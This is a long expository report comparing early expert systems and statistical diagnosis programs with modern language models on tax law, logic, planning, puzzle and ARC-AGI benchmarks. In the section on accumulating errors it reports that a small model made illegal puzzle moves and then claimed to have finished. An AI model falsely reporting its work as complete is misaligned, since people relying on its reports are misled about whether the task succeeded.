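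The group entered the findings from the first examination by the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, and did not show the program's output to the doctors. The program's top choice matched the eventual diagnosis in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), often several hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program missed one of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors missed ten. It mistook harmless pain for appendicitis in six patients, and the doctors did so in 27. The group counted as program failures eight patients with conditions outside the program's list and two whose findings the doctors could not agree on.

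This trial compared the system with doctors, but the group also tested the effect of where its numbers came from. They kept the formula and replaced the measured frequencies with clinicians' own estimates. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that accuracy fell significantly. This is unusually clean evidence that people can be poor sources of the numbers a diagnosis depends on, even in a field they know well.

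In a later Leeds trial with 552 patients, the program scored 91.5% and the senior doctors 81.2%. The doctors improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again after the trial ended. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on 16,737 patients in eight centres, where doctors' initial diagnoses were right in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards. Such before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes introduced with it. Hasman notes that doctors did better simply by using the structured form for recording data.

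The program had many of the weaknesses of expert systems. Frequencies from one hospital could mislead at another, where doctors used the same medical terms differently and saw a different mix of patients. Attempts to add gynaecological disorders and other conditions failed. A desktop version took five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 a day, and few hospitals used it routinely.

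### Rules learned from soybeans

The Leeds program used frequencies instead of rules. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, kept rules but had a program derive them from examples. In a 1980 study, they compared the program's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that plant pathologists had described.

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes a system that covered 17 diseases. The researchers chose 41 features that a grower could observe without a microscope, such as leaf spots, rainfall and the month. They wrote one set of weighted rules from pathologists' descriptions, with crucial signs contributing 80% of a rule's score and confirming signs 20%. To produce a second set, they gave a learning program a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed,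 and it generated if-then rules that fitted those cases. They then ran both sets on 340 cases.

| | Expert-derived rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The expert-derived rules nearly always listed the correct disease, but in a quarter of the cases they ranked another above it. The pathologists evidently knew which signs mattered but were much less successful at stating how much each should count. The Leeds doctors had the same difficulty with their estimates.

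Michalski and colleagues chose the scoring method and the minimum score for each rule set by experiment, which may have inflated the results of both. The study is also harder to repeat because the data changed as it circulated. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email to other researchers, discusses differences between the 1980 paper and the soybean files that people were then using. Learning still required specialists, who had picked the features and diagnosed every training case. But pathologists diagnose plants as part of their ordinary work, which does not include explaining how they do it.

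### Evidence from a shared source

Simple Bayes had a good record in the 1960s and early 1970s, yet most medical AI researchers abandoned it. Critics thought its independence assumption would cause unacceptable errors in larger fields, according to Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani's *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992). One group had found that accuracy fell as a program took in more findings. The replacements for simple Bayes included certainty factors and INTERNIST-1's points.

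Certainty factors rest on assumptions of their own. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of news reports after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Suppose that a radio station, a television channel and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths. To put made-up numbers on it, let the probability of so many deaths be 0.2 before any report, and let a news source report them with probability 0.8 if they happened and 0.2 if they did not. If each outlet has its own source, the two possibilities compare as follows:

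- thousands died: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1024
- they did not: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0064

The probability that thousands died is 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0064), or 94%.

Now suppose that all three outlets copied one news agency. A belief network can represent this as a diagram in which arrows join uncertain statements, and each statement has a table of probabilities that depends only on the statements with arrows pointing to it. One arrow runs from the deaths to the agency's report, and three more run from that report to the outlets. The agency's report is the only direct evidence of the deaths, so the comparison is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 against 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability is 50%. The outlets' copies don't change this probability, because once the agency has reported the deaths, the outlets would print the story whether or not it was true.

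A report that is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false has a certainty factor of 0.75. Three such reports combine to 1 − 0.25³, or 0.98, which corresponds to the 94% above. The formula gives 0.98 in both situations because a rule has no place to record where its evidence came from.

Heckerman's other example is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Two neighbours telephone Mr Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing. With the probabilities in Heckerman's network, the calls raise the chance of a burglary from 1 in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000. Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake. The chance that the alarm is really ringing rises from 17% to 73%, but the chance of a burglary drops to about 6 in 10,000, since the earthquake would explain the alarm. A system with the rule "if alarm then burglary" would wrongly raise the chance of a burglary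 after the report, because it treats any evidence for the alarm as evidence for a burglary.

Edward Shortliffe devised certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan. He and Heckerman later concluded, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that belief networks overcome many of the certainty-factor model's limitations.

### Pathfinder

The theoretical objections did not show how much the scoring method mattered in practice. MYCIN's drug choices had barely changed when researchers rounded its numbers. In 1983, Stanford University and the University of Southern California began Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists identify lymph node diseases. It was a more demanding test of the scoring method because it had to choose among dozens of diseases, some harmless and some lethal.

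Its developers abandoned the first, rule-based version, which ignored uncertainty and irritated the specialist with irrelevant questions. They turned to a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, another scheme for combining evidence, and later replaced it with simple Bayes without telling the specialist. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman tested this impression formally in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). A trainee pathologist examined slides from 26 patients, two of whom Heckerman later excluded, and entered the findings. Three methods then computed the likely diseases from the same expert probabilities: simple Bayes, Dempster–Shafer, and a method closely related to certainty factors. Simple Bayes and the method related to certainty factors each chose the same diagnosis as the specialist in 17 of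 24 cases, and Dempster–Shafer did so in 12. The specialist also rated the full lists of probabilities without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred those from simple Bayes.

Heckerman and colleagues later described this as greater accuracy than certainty factors. That is true of the ratings, although the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07). The two methods tied on diagnoses. The specialist who set the standard had also supplied the probabilities, so the test measured how well each method reproduced one person's judgement.

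*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared simple Bayes with a belief network on 53 cases. It expressed the harm from wrong diagnoses as the risk of immediate death that the specialist would accept to avoid that harm.

| | Simple Bayes | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | about 48 hours | about 85 hours |
| Probabilities the specialist supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
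| Specialist's average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the specialist's | 47 | 50 |
| Average harm, as a risk of death | 340 in a million | 16 in a million |

The difference in harm comes from a handful of cases and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), while the evidence for the difference in ratings is much stronger (*p* = 0.007). In 12 cases the specialist rated the network's output well above that of simple Bayes. Only three of these involved related findings. In five others the network did better because the specialist had answered narrower questions for it, such as how a certain type of cell looks in a given disease instead of how cells look in general. Much of the gain therefore came from a better way of interviewing him.

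Simple Bayes also assumes that a patient has only one disease at a time. In *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, Heckerman used 20 difficult published cases to test a "noisy-OR" model, in which each of a patient's diseases may independently cause a finding. Its results were closer to the reference diagnoses than those of simple Bayes or the certainty-factor formula.

### Speech and translation

Writing rules for speech is harder than writing rules for diagnosing lymph-node disease, because the sound of a word varies with the speaker and the sentence. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year project to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Two of the main entries came from Carnegie Mellon University.

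Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and phrases, which posted hypotheses to a shared store, called a blackboard, and built on one another's. Harpy's developers combined the pronunciations and the permitted sentences beforehand into a single network of about 15,000 states. The program searched this network for the path that best fitted the recording, dropping all but the most promising paths as it went. In 1976 Harpy interpreted about 95% of its test sentences correctly, and Hearsay-II about 90% on a smaller test. Harpy also needed less computing.

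People had written the pronunciations and grammar in both programs, so the result showed the advantage of one uniform search over many interacting modules, not of learning. Harpy took its network partly from Dragon, an earlier program that James Baker built at the same university using a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the parts of each sound. Each state has a probability of leading to the next and a probability of producing each possible acoustic measurement. A training procedure can estimate these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to describe what a vowel looks like in a sound wave.

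Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed the same approach, choosing the words that maximise

*P*(recording | words) × *P*(words).

The first factor comes from the hidden Markov model and the second from counts of word sequences in text. In 1988 Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon program by Kai-Fu Lee, recognized 96% of words correctly on a 997-word task without being adjusted to the speaker, when a tight grammar limited which words could come next, and 71% with no grammar. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* credits hidden Markov models with launching the big-data approach to AI in the 1980s.

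The IBM group then applied its formula to translation. Its Candide system learned to translate French into English from well over a million sentence pairs in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. Its main rival was Systran, a commercial program whose dictionaries and grammar rules linguists had been extending by hand since the 1960s. In DARPA's 1993 evaluation, human judges gave Candide the higher score for fluency (0.58 against 0.54) and Systran the higher score for preserving the meaning (0.74 against 0.67), which was the more important measure.

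Google used Systran for most languages until 2007, when it completed the switch to its own statistical system. The size of the quality gap by then depends on how quality is measured. The usual automatic score, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Statistical systems could be tuned to raise it, and in some comparisons human judges preferred Systran's output even though its BLEU score was lower. The statistical method's clearer advantage was that adding a language pair required a collection of translated texts instead of years of work by linguists.

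### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), concluded from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that general methods that can exploit more computing power, namely search and learning, work best in the long run, and by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, he wrote, which makes building in human knowledge look like the way to improve a program. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so within little more than the length of a typical project, a general method can use far more of it and overtake a program built on human expertise. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak lists the cases as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

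Computer vision fits the argument best. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph. A neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures with two graphics processors had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed visual features. Neither the data nor the processors would have been available twenty years earlier.

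The older contests fit this pattern less well. The Leeds program needed a table of frequencies and some multiplication, and the soybean rules came from a few hundred cases. In both, the advantage came from information that specialists could not state accurately, and faster computers contributed little. Harpy beat Hearsay-II while using less computation.

Chess supports Sutton's claim but not the broader one that learning beats hand-built programs. Sutton points out that massive, deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The winner, IBM's Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions a second but learned almost nothing from data. It judged each position by thousands of features that its developers had chosen with a grandmaster's help. The strongest chess programs of 2012 still combined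 search with a largely hand-written formula for judging positions.

Logic solvers also kept their lead throughout the period. A typical solver takes a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Between the mid-1990s and the 2000s, solvers went from handling problems with hundreds of variables to some with a million, and chip makers used them to check circuit designs. Much of the gain came from recording the cause of each dead end so that the program never repeats it. Better algorithms mattered at least as much as faster computers. Statistical learning played a supporting role in programs such as SATzilla, which won several medals at the 2007 solver competition. It used data from past runs to predict which existing solver would be fastest on a new problem.

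Classical planners, which find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, are the most awkward case for Sutton. The best general planners of the 2000s worked out their own guidance from the description of the problem, as he would expect. But at the 2002 international planning competition, a separate track admitted planners with hand-written advice about each subject, such as how to load trucks sensibly. These planners solved more problems, and larger ones, than the fully automatic entries. The price was that somebody had to write new advice for every subject, which is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again. (Language models have since attempted the same kind of planning problem.)

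The statistical programs did best on tasks with noisy input, such as a patient's account of a pain, a spotted leaf or a recorded voice. These tasks also had many past cases with known answers, and nobody could write down a complete set of correct rules for them. Chess, circuit checking and planning have exact input and short, fully known rules. The hard part is searching the consequences of those rules, and a program gains little from a record of what usually happens.

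Broad medical diagnosis had noisy input and no complete rules, but it lacked the data to learn from. Pathfinder covered the diseases of only one type of tissue, yet Heckerman and colleagues judged that measuring its probabilities, some of them around one in a million, would take a great deal of time and money, so they asked a specialist to estimate them. QMR's developers had more than 600 diseases to cover, and they also continued to rely on judgement for their numbers.

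## Language models on logic, law and planning problems, 2019–2026

Tax questions, logic puzzles and planning problems have exact rules and answers that a computer can check, so they suit rule-based programs well. Early neural language models did little better than guessing on the hardest of these problems. Reasoning models have since closed much of the gap with rule-based programs, and in planning the best models now solve about as many problems as specialised programs.

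### Tax law and the SARA test

During the expert systems boom, programmers turned statutes into rules. In the 1980s one group translated most of the British Nationality Act into about 150 rules in a version of Prolog, a programming language that chains backward through if-then rules much as MYCIN did. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) used the same method to set a standard for neural networks. Its test, SARA, consists of nine slightly simplified sections of the US tax code and 376 short invented cases. In 276 cases the question is whether a statement about the law follows, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes.

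Each rule is fairly simple. One sets the tax at $3,315 plus 28% of income over $22,100, so a taxable income of $40,000 gives a tax of 3,315 + 0.28 × 17,900 = $8,327. The hard part is everything before this step, such as determining whether the person counts as married that year and which deductions apply.

Holzenberger and colleagues translated the statutes and the cases into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program answered every question correctly. This shows that the rules and the engine were sound, but people had already interpreted the text. The neural networks in the study worked from the English text. They included BERT, an early language model from Google, and a version of it further trained on court decisions. On the yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, the networks scored between 48% and 55%. For the tax amounts, the researchers accepted any answer within $5,000 or 10%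 of the right one, whichever was larger. No network scored above 20%, the same score a program would get by always answering $11,023. Removing the statutes barely changed the networks' scores, so they were evidently not using them.

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 questions that asked for a tax amount because OpenAI's GPT-3 handled large numbers so badly. Later models improved quickly. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues gave a range of models the statutes and required the exact amount of tax.

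| | Yes-or-no questions (%) | Tax amounts (%) | Tax amounts, altered version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Prolog program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 10 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86 | 42 | 32 |
| o1 | 93 | 72 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 80 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 82 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | 81 | 73 |

The altered version tested whether the models were relying on memory. SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen it in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues mixed the original text of each case with reworded copies and asked the models to pick out the original. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. Because a model can recognise a text without remembering the answer, the researchers also changed the figures in both the statutes and the cases. They ran the Prolog program to get a new answer key, so its 100% in that column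 is true by definition. GPT-5 lost six points and GPT-5.1 lost sixteen. The researchers took such drops as evidence that the models reason unreliably about new cases. Memory probably did help, but the models still got most of the altered cases right, and those cases cannot have been in their training text.

Exact-match scores also don't show how large the mistakes are. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) estimated the cost of mistakes by counting overpaid tax in full and adding the legal penalty for large underpayments. GPT-5 calculated 76 of the 100 tax amounts correctly, but its mistakes would have cost an average of $299 per case, compared with the $270 the average American spends on filing a tax return. The $299 estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a few expensive errors.

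Two other tests are harder than SARA as a whole. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) selected 35 difficult tax amounts from SARA, and no model got more than 44.4% of them right, though with so few cases the margin of error is about 15 points either way. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used complete tax returns prepared by accountants, in which some lines depend on a chain of up to 30 earlier calculations. GPT-6 filled in 83% of the lines correctly but got every line right in only 38% of the returns. With web search, it completed 66% of the returns correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, scoring 40% without search and 64% with it. GPT-6 scored 95% at the first attempt when it wrote a program from the forms and instructions and a computer ran the program on the returns.

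Rule-based tax programs have the upkeep problem that DEC had with XCON. OpenTaxSolver, a free program that volunteers maintain, has more than 16,000 lines of code for 2025 and needed three additional forms that year. The US tax authority's own filing program cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Hand-written rules can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 lines of a program written by Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found seven disagreements. Six were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. SARA avoids this upkeep because its statutes never change, although Congress has since amended or repealed some of the originals.

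### Chaining rules in ordinary English

Tax questions mix logic with arithmetic and legal vocabulary. Other researchers tried to isolate the logic by writing facts and if-then rules as plain English sentences and asking what follows from them. For example, a test based on the grocer's program from the start of this report could give the three rules and the fact that the refrigerator stood at 12 °C for six hours, then ask whether the milk is unsafe and whether the smoked salmon is. An inference engine answers any such question correctly if someone has translated the sentences into formal language.

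Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on computer-generated logic puzzles written as sentences. The networks reached 99% accuracy, and still scored above 95% on puzzles that needed much longer chains of rules than those in training. They had learned to imitate an inference engine, at least for sentences in a narrow artificial style. The network in *ProofWriter* (2020) also wrote out the proof, listed everything that followed from the rules, and named the missing fact that would make a statement true.

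The *ProofWriter* benchmark uses the open-world assumption, under which a statement that cannot be proved or disproved counts as unknown. The right answer about the salmon would be "unknown", since no rule mentions fish.

FOLIO is a harder dataset, written by specialists in more natural language. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) describes it as more varied than the artificial sets but still strictly logically valid. GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance on part of it in 2022. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% to 87% when they had to express their reasoning in formal code. When either model answered "true" or "false", it was right at least 94% of the time. Most of their mistakes were therefore answers of "uncertain" when a firm conclusion did follow. A doctor or lawyer would usually prefer this kind of error to a confident wrong answer.

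The artificial sets are now too easy to show differences between the best systems. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), five language models joined to a solver all scored 100% on PrOntoQA, another artificial set. They averaged about 97% on ProofWriter and 88% on FOLIO. The remaining difficulty on FOLIO is largely in translating the problems into formal logic, since a solver makes no mistakes once it has a correct translation.

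Length is the other remaining difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on filling in missing parts of formal proofs. The main obstacle was no longer filling individual gaps but keeping track of a proof across hundreds of steps. On the strictest measure, GPT-5.4 scored half as high as GPT-5.2, though on only 50 problems.

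### Planning against competition winners

Classical planners were among the symbolic programs that statistical learning had not overtaken by 2012. PlanBench, a test from 2023, gave language models the kind of problems these planners solve. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A classical planner solves all of them. GPT-4 solved about a third, and almost none after the test's developers replaced the familiar words with misleading ones. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, solved about 98% of the ordinary versions and about half of the reworded ones.

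PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. It compares language models with planners on 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, elevator scheduling, package delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The planners were LAMA, the usual baseline, and two winners from the same competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem. The language models had one attempt at each problem and could not run code. A separate program checked every plan they produced.

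Corrêa and colleagues also made a disguised version of every problem by replacing the names of all objects and actions with random strings. This does not affect a planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. A later version of the paper added newer models.

| | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
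| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner by 11 problems, a small margin given that each problem was attempted only once. Results also varied widely by subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro led at making sandwiches for children with allergies, where the plans are repetitive (44 of 45, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu), while LAMA led at coordinating planetary rovers (34 against 16). But language models rose from zero to parity with the planners in only a few years, without anyone writing planning rules for them.

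The disguised problems are the better test of whether a model follows the stated rules or relies on training text about blocks and trucks. Every model that solved any ordinary problems solved fewer disguised ones, but the loss shrank from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of the eight subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified the subject from its structure despite the random strings, for instance by recognising a box-pushing grid as Sokoban. In the other four, it never identified the subject but still solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 ordinary ones, so recognition cannot explain much of its success.

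The planners used far less computing power. They often finish within seconds on one core, while a model such as DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Any plan a planner produces is also guaranteed to be valid, while a model's plan has to be checked, though this takes little computation. The comparison accepted any valid plan, but classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one.

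Models seem to work out plans rather than recall ready-made answers. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved Blocksworld problems by listing which blocks were in the way and dealing with them in order, and the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan. Smaller models had more uneven results. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested open models of up to 27 billion weights. Larger size and longer reasoning improved judgments of whether one action was possible and what it would change, but helped little with questions about which situations could ever be reached, which require a view of the whole problem. The study did not include the strongest models.

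### How errors accumulate

People who doubt that language models can reason at length often argue that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 99%, one wrong step ruins the answer, and errors are independent, then the probability of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 4 in 100,000. An inference engine makes no errors of this kind, so longer chains do not reduce its accuracy.

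The 37% figure is arithmetically correct, but it depends on every error being permanent. That assumption often fails, because a reasoning model can notice an error and go back. If the model checks each step, catches nine errors out of ten and redoes those steps, the chance that a step is left wrong falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%. Apart from the checks, the extra work is small, because the model repeats only about one step in a hundred.

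In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. If it had a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, and never corrected an error, its chance of producing a valid plan that long would be about 3 in 100 million. So the model either makes far fewer errors per step or corrects most of them, and the plan alone does not show which.

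Models do not correct their mistakes automatically. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model without reasoning training, attempted a puzzle that requires 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and continued with dozens more invalid moves before reporting that it had finished. The calculation describes a model like this well, because nothing it did after the illegal move could make the answer correct.

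Checking also fails when the same misunderstanding affects both the work and the check. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-5 calculate each tax amount twice and accepted the answer only if the two results matched. Wrong answers fell from 24 to 9, with only three correct answers lost. Two independent errors would hardly ever agree to the dollar, so in those nine cases the model presumably misread a rule the same way both times.

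When a model's errors cluster, it can complete a long task perfectly more often than its accuracy on each step suggests. GPT-6 got 83% of the lines right on the complete tax returns that Han and colleagues used. If its errors had been independent, only about 40% of five-line returns would have been perfect. Tax returns have many more than five lines, yet 38% of GPT-6's were perfect, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in particular returns.

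### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, and ten take at least 1,023.

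"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) reported that reasoning models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle reliably with five or six disks, and almost never with more than eight. The models also used less reasoning on problems they could not solve. The paper attracted wide attention because it appeared to show that the models were not reasoning at all, even on the easy problems where they seemed to be.

Accumulated errors could produce much of this pattern in the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent and never corrected, its accuracy would be about 99.3% per move, and at that accuracy it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles. The collapse looks sudden because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even if accuracy per move stays the same.

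The Apple researchers answered this objection. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when they turned off the random draws that normally pick each word, so chance in picking words was not the main cause. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a model can make mistakes without random draws. Their better evidence is that models failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves and a Checker Jumping puzzle that takes 24. With 99% accuracy per move, the models would have solved about 90% and 79% of these, respectively, so they failed because they had trouble working out what to do, not because slips slowly built up.

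Critics replied that the test confused reasoning with writing out long lists. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested several of the same models on the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, by requesting a short program that would print the solution. Their programs were nearly always correct. The trial was preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have learned it from many examples. The comment also pointed out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked models down for not solving them.

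*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles and partly supported each side. With the impossible versions removed, models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when solving it a few moves at a time. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), letting models make one move at a time and see the result did not help them get further. So answer length was not the only obstacle for the models of 2025.

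*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported an error-free solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For an even chance of finishing without any correction, a model would have to make no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. The researchers split the task into single moves, had a fresh copy of the model work out each move and the resulting position, and took repeated votes until one answer was clearly ahead. The voting worked because copies of the model seldom made the same mistake on such a simple step. The result does not refute Apple's finding, which concerned models working alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, still describes a sharp collapse once the puzzle outgrows a model's ability to track the disks.

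Despite such limits, language models have been used in research mathematics, where a proof fails if any step is wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades.

### AlexNot and ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, requires the program to discover the rules, which all of the tests above supply. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but all draw on simple ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. People typically take a couple of minutes per puzzle. The puzzles should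 be difficult for rule-based programs because nobody can write the rules in advance, and for neural networks because a handful of examples is very little to learn from.

In 2026 the independent researchers Nicky Case and Nora Danger tested AlexNot, a symbolic program with no neural network. It builds small programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, changes them at random over many generations, and keeps the ones that explain the examples with the least code. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising changes. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public test set of ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version. AlexNot used 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle, which cost about $0.000035. The winning program is readable code, so a person can see exactly what rule AlexNot found.

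They compared this score with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, although those came from a private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24.03% and the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, 91.25%. Four teams passed 85% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another 2026 entry, in which copies of a language model write programs to transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise them.

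| ARC-AGI-2 entry | Score | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | 13.33% | Public set |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% | Contest's private set |
| AlexNot combined with the 2025 winner's neural system | 31.53% | Contest's public leaderboard |
| Frieder's entry | 87.22% | Contest's public leaderboard |
| Winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | Contest's private set |

The differences between the test sets could not plausibly account for a gap of more than 70 points. AlexNot is also remarkably cheap. Frieder's entry had four graphics processors for twelve hours, or about 12 processor-minutes for each of the 240 puzzles in a contest set. AlexNot would be the better choice for anyone with many easy puzzles and very little money. Case and Danger present it as evidence that symbolic methods can contribute more than most researchers expect, but they do not recommend a return to purely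 symbolic AI.

AlexNot and Frieder's entry both look for a program that reproduces the examples, and both can run a candidate to check it. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices for the entry's high score, but the most obvious difference is where the candidates come from. AlexNot's come from random changes and a few hand-written detectors, while a language model can draw on everything it has learned about code and pictures. The 13.33% score is therefore a rough measure of how far a little hand-written knowledge and a simple search can go on problems with unknown rules.

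The companies' strongest models now compete mainly on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, under the foundation's standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own software. The setup also mattered for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense older material instead of losing it. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December. Case and Danger have so far offered only a design sketch of how AlexNot might play these games.

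## Language models on the expert systems' medical cases, 2023–2026

Unlike tax questions and planning problems, diagnosis has no complete set of rules, and the diagnostic programs of the 1990s often missed the right disease. Since 2023, several groups have compared those programs with language models directly by giving both the same patient cases, and others have run language models alone on cases that once tested the older programs.

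### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

Feldman and colleagues, a group at Massachusetts General Hospital that includes DXplain's developers, compared DXplain with the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on the 36 unpublished cases from the 1999 study of QMR and Iliad. By 2024 DXplain's knowledge base contained more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, and it included all 36 correct diagnoses.

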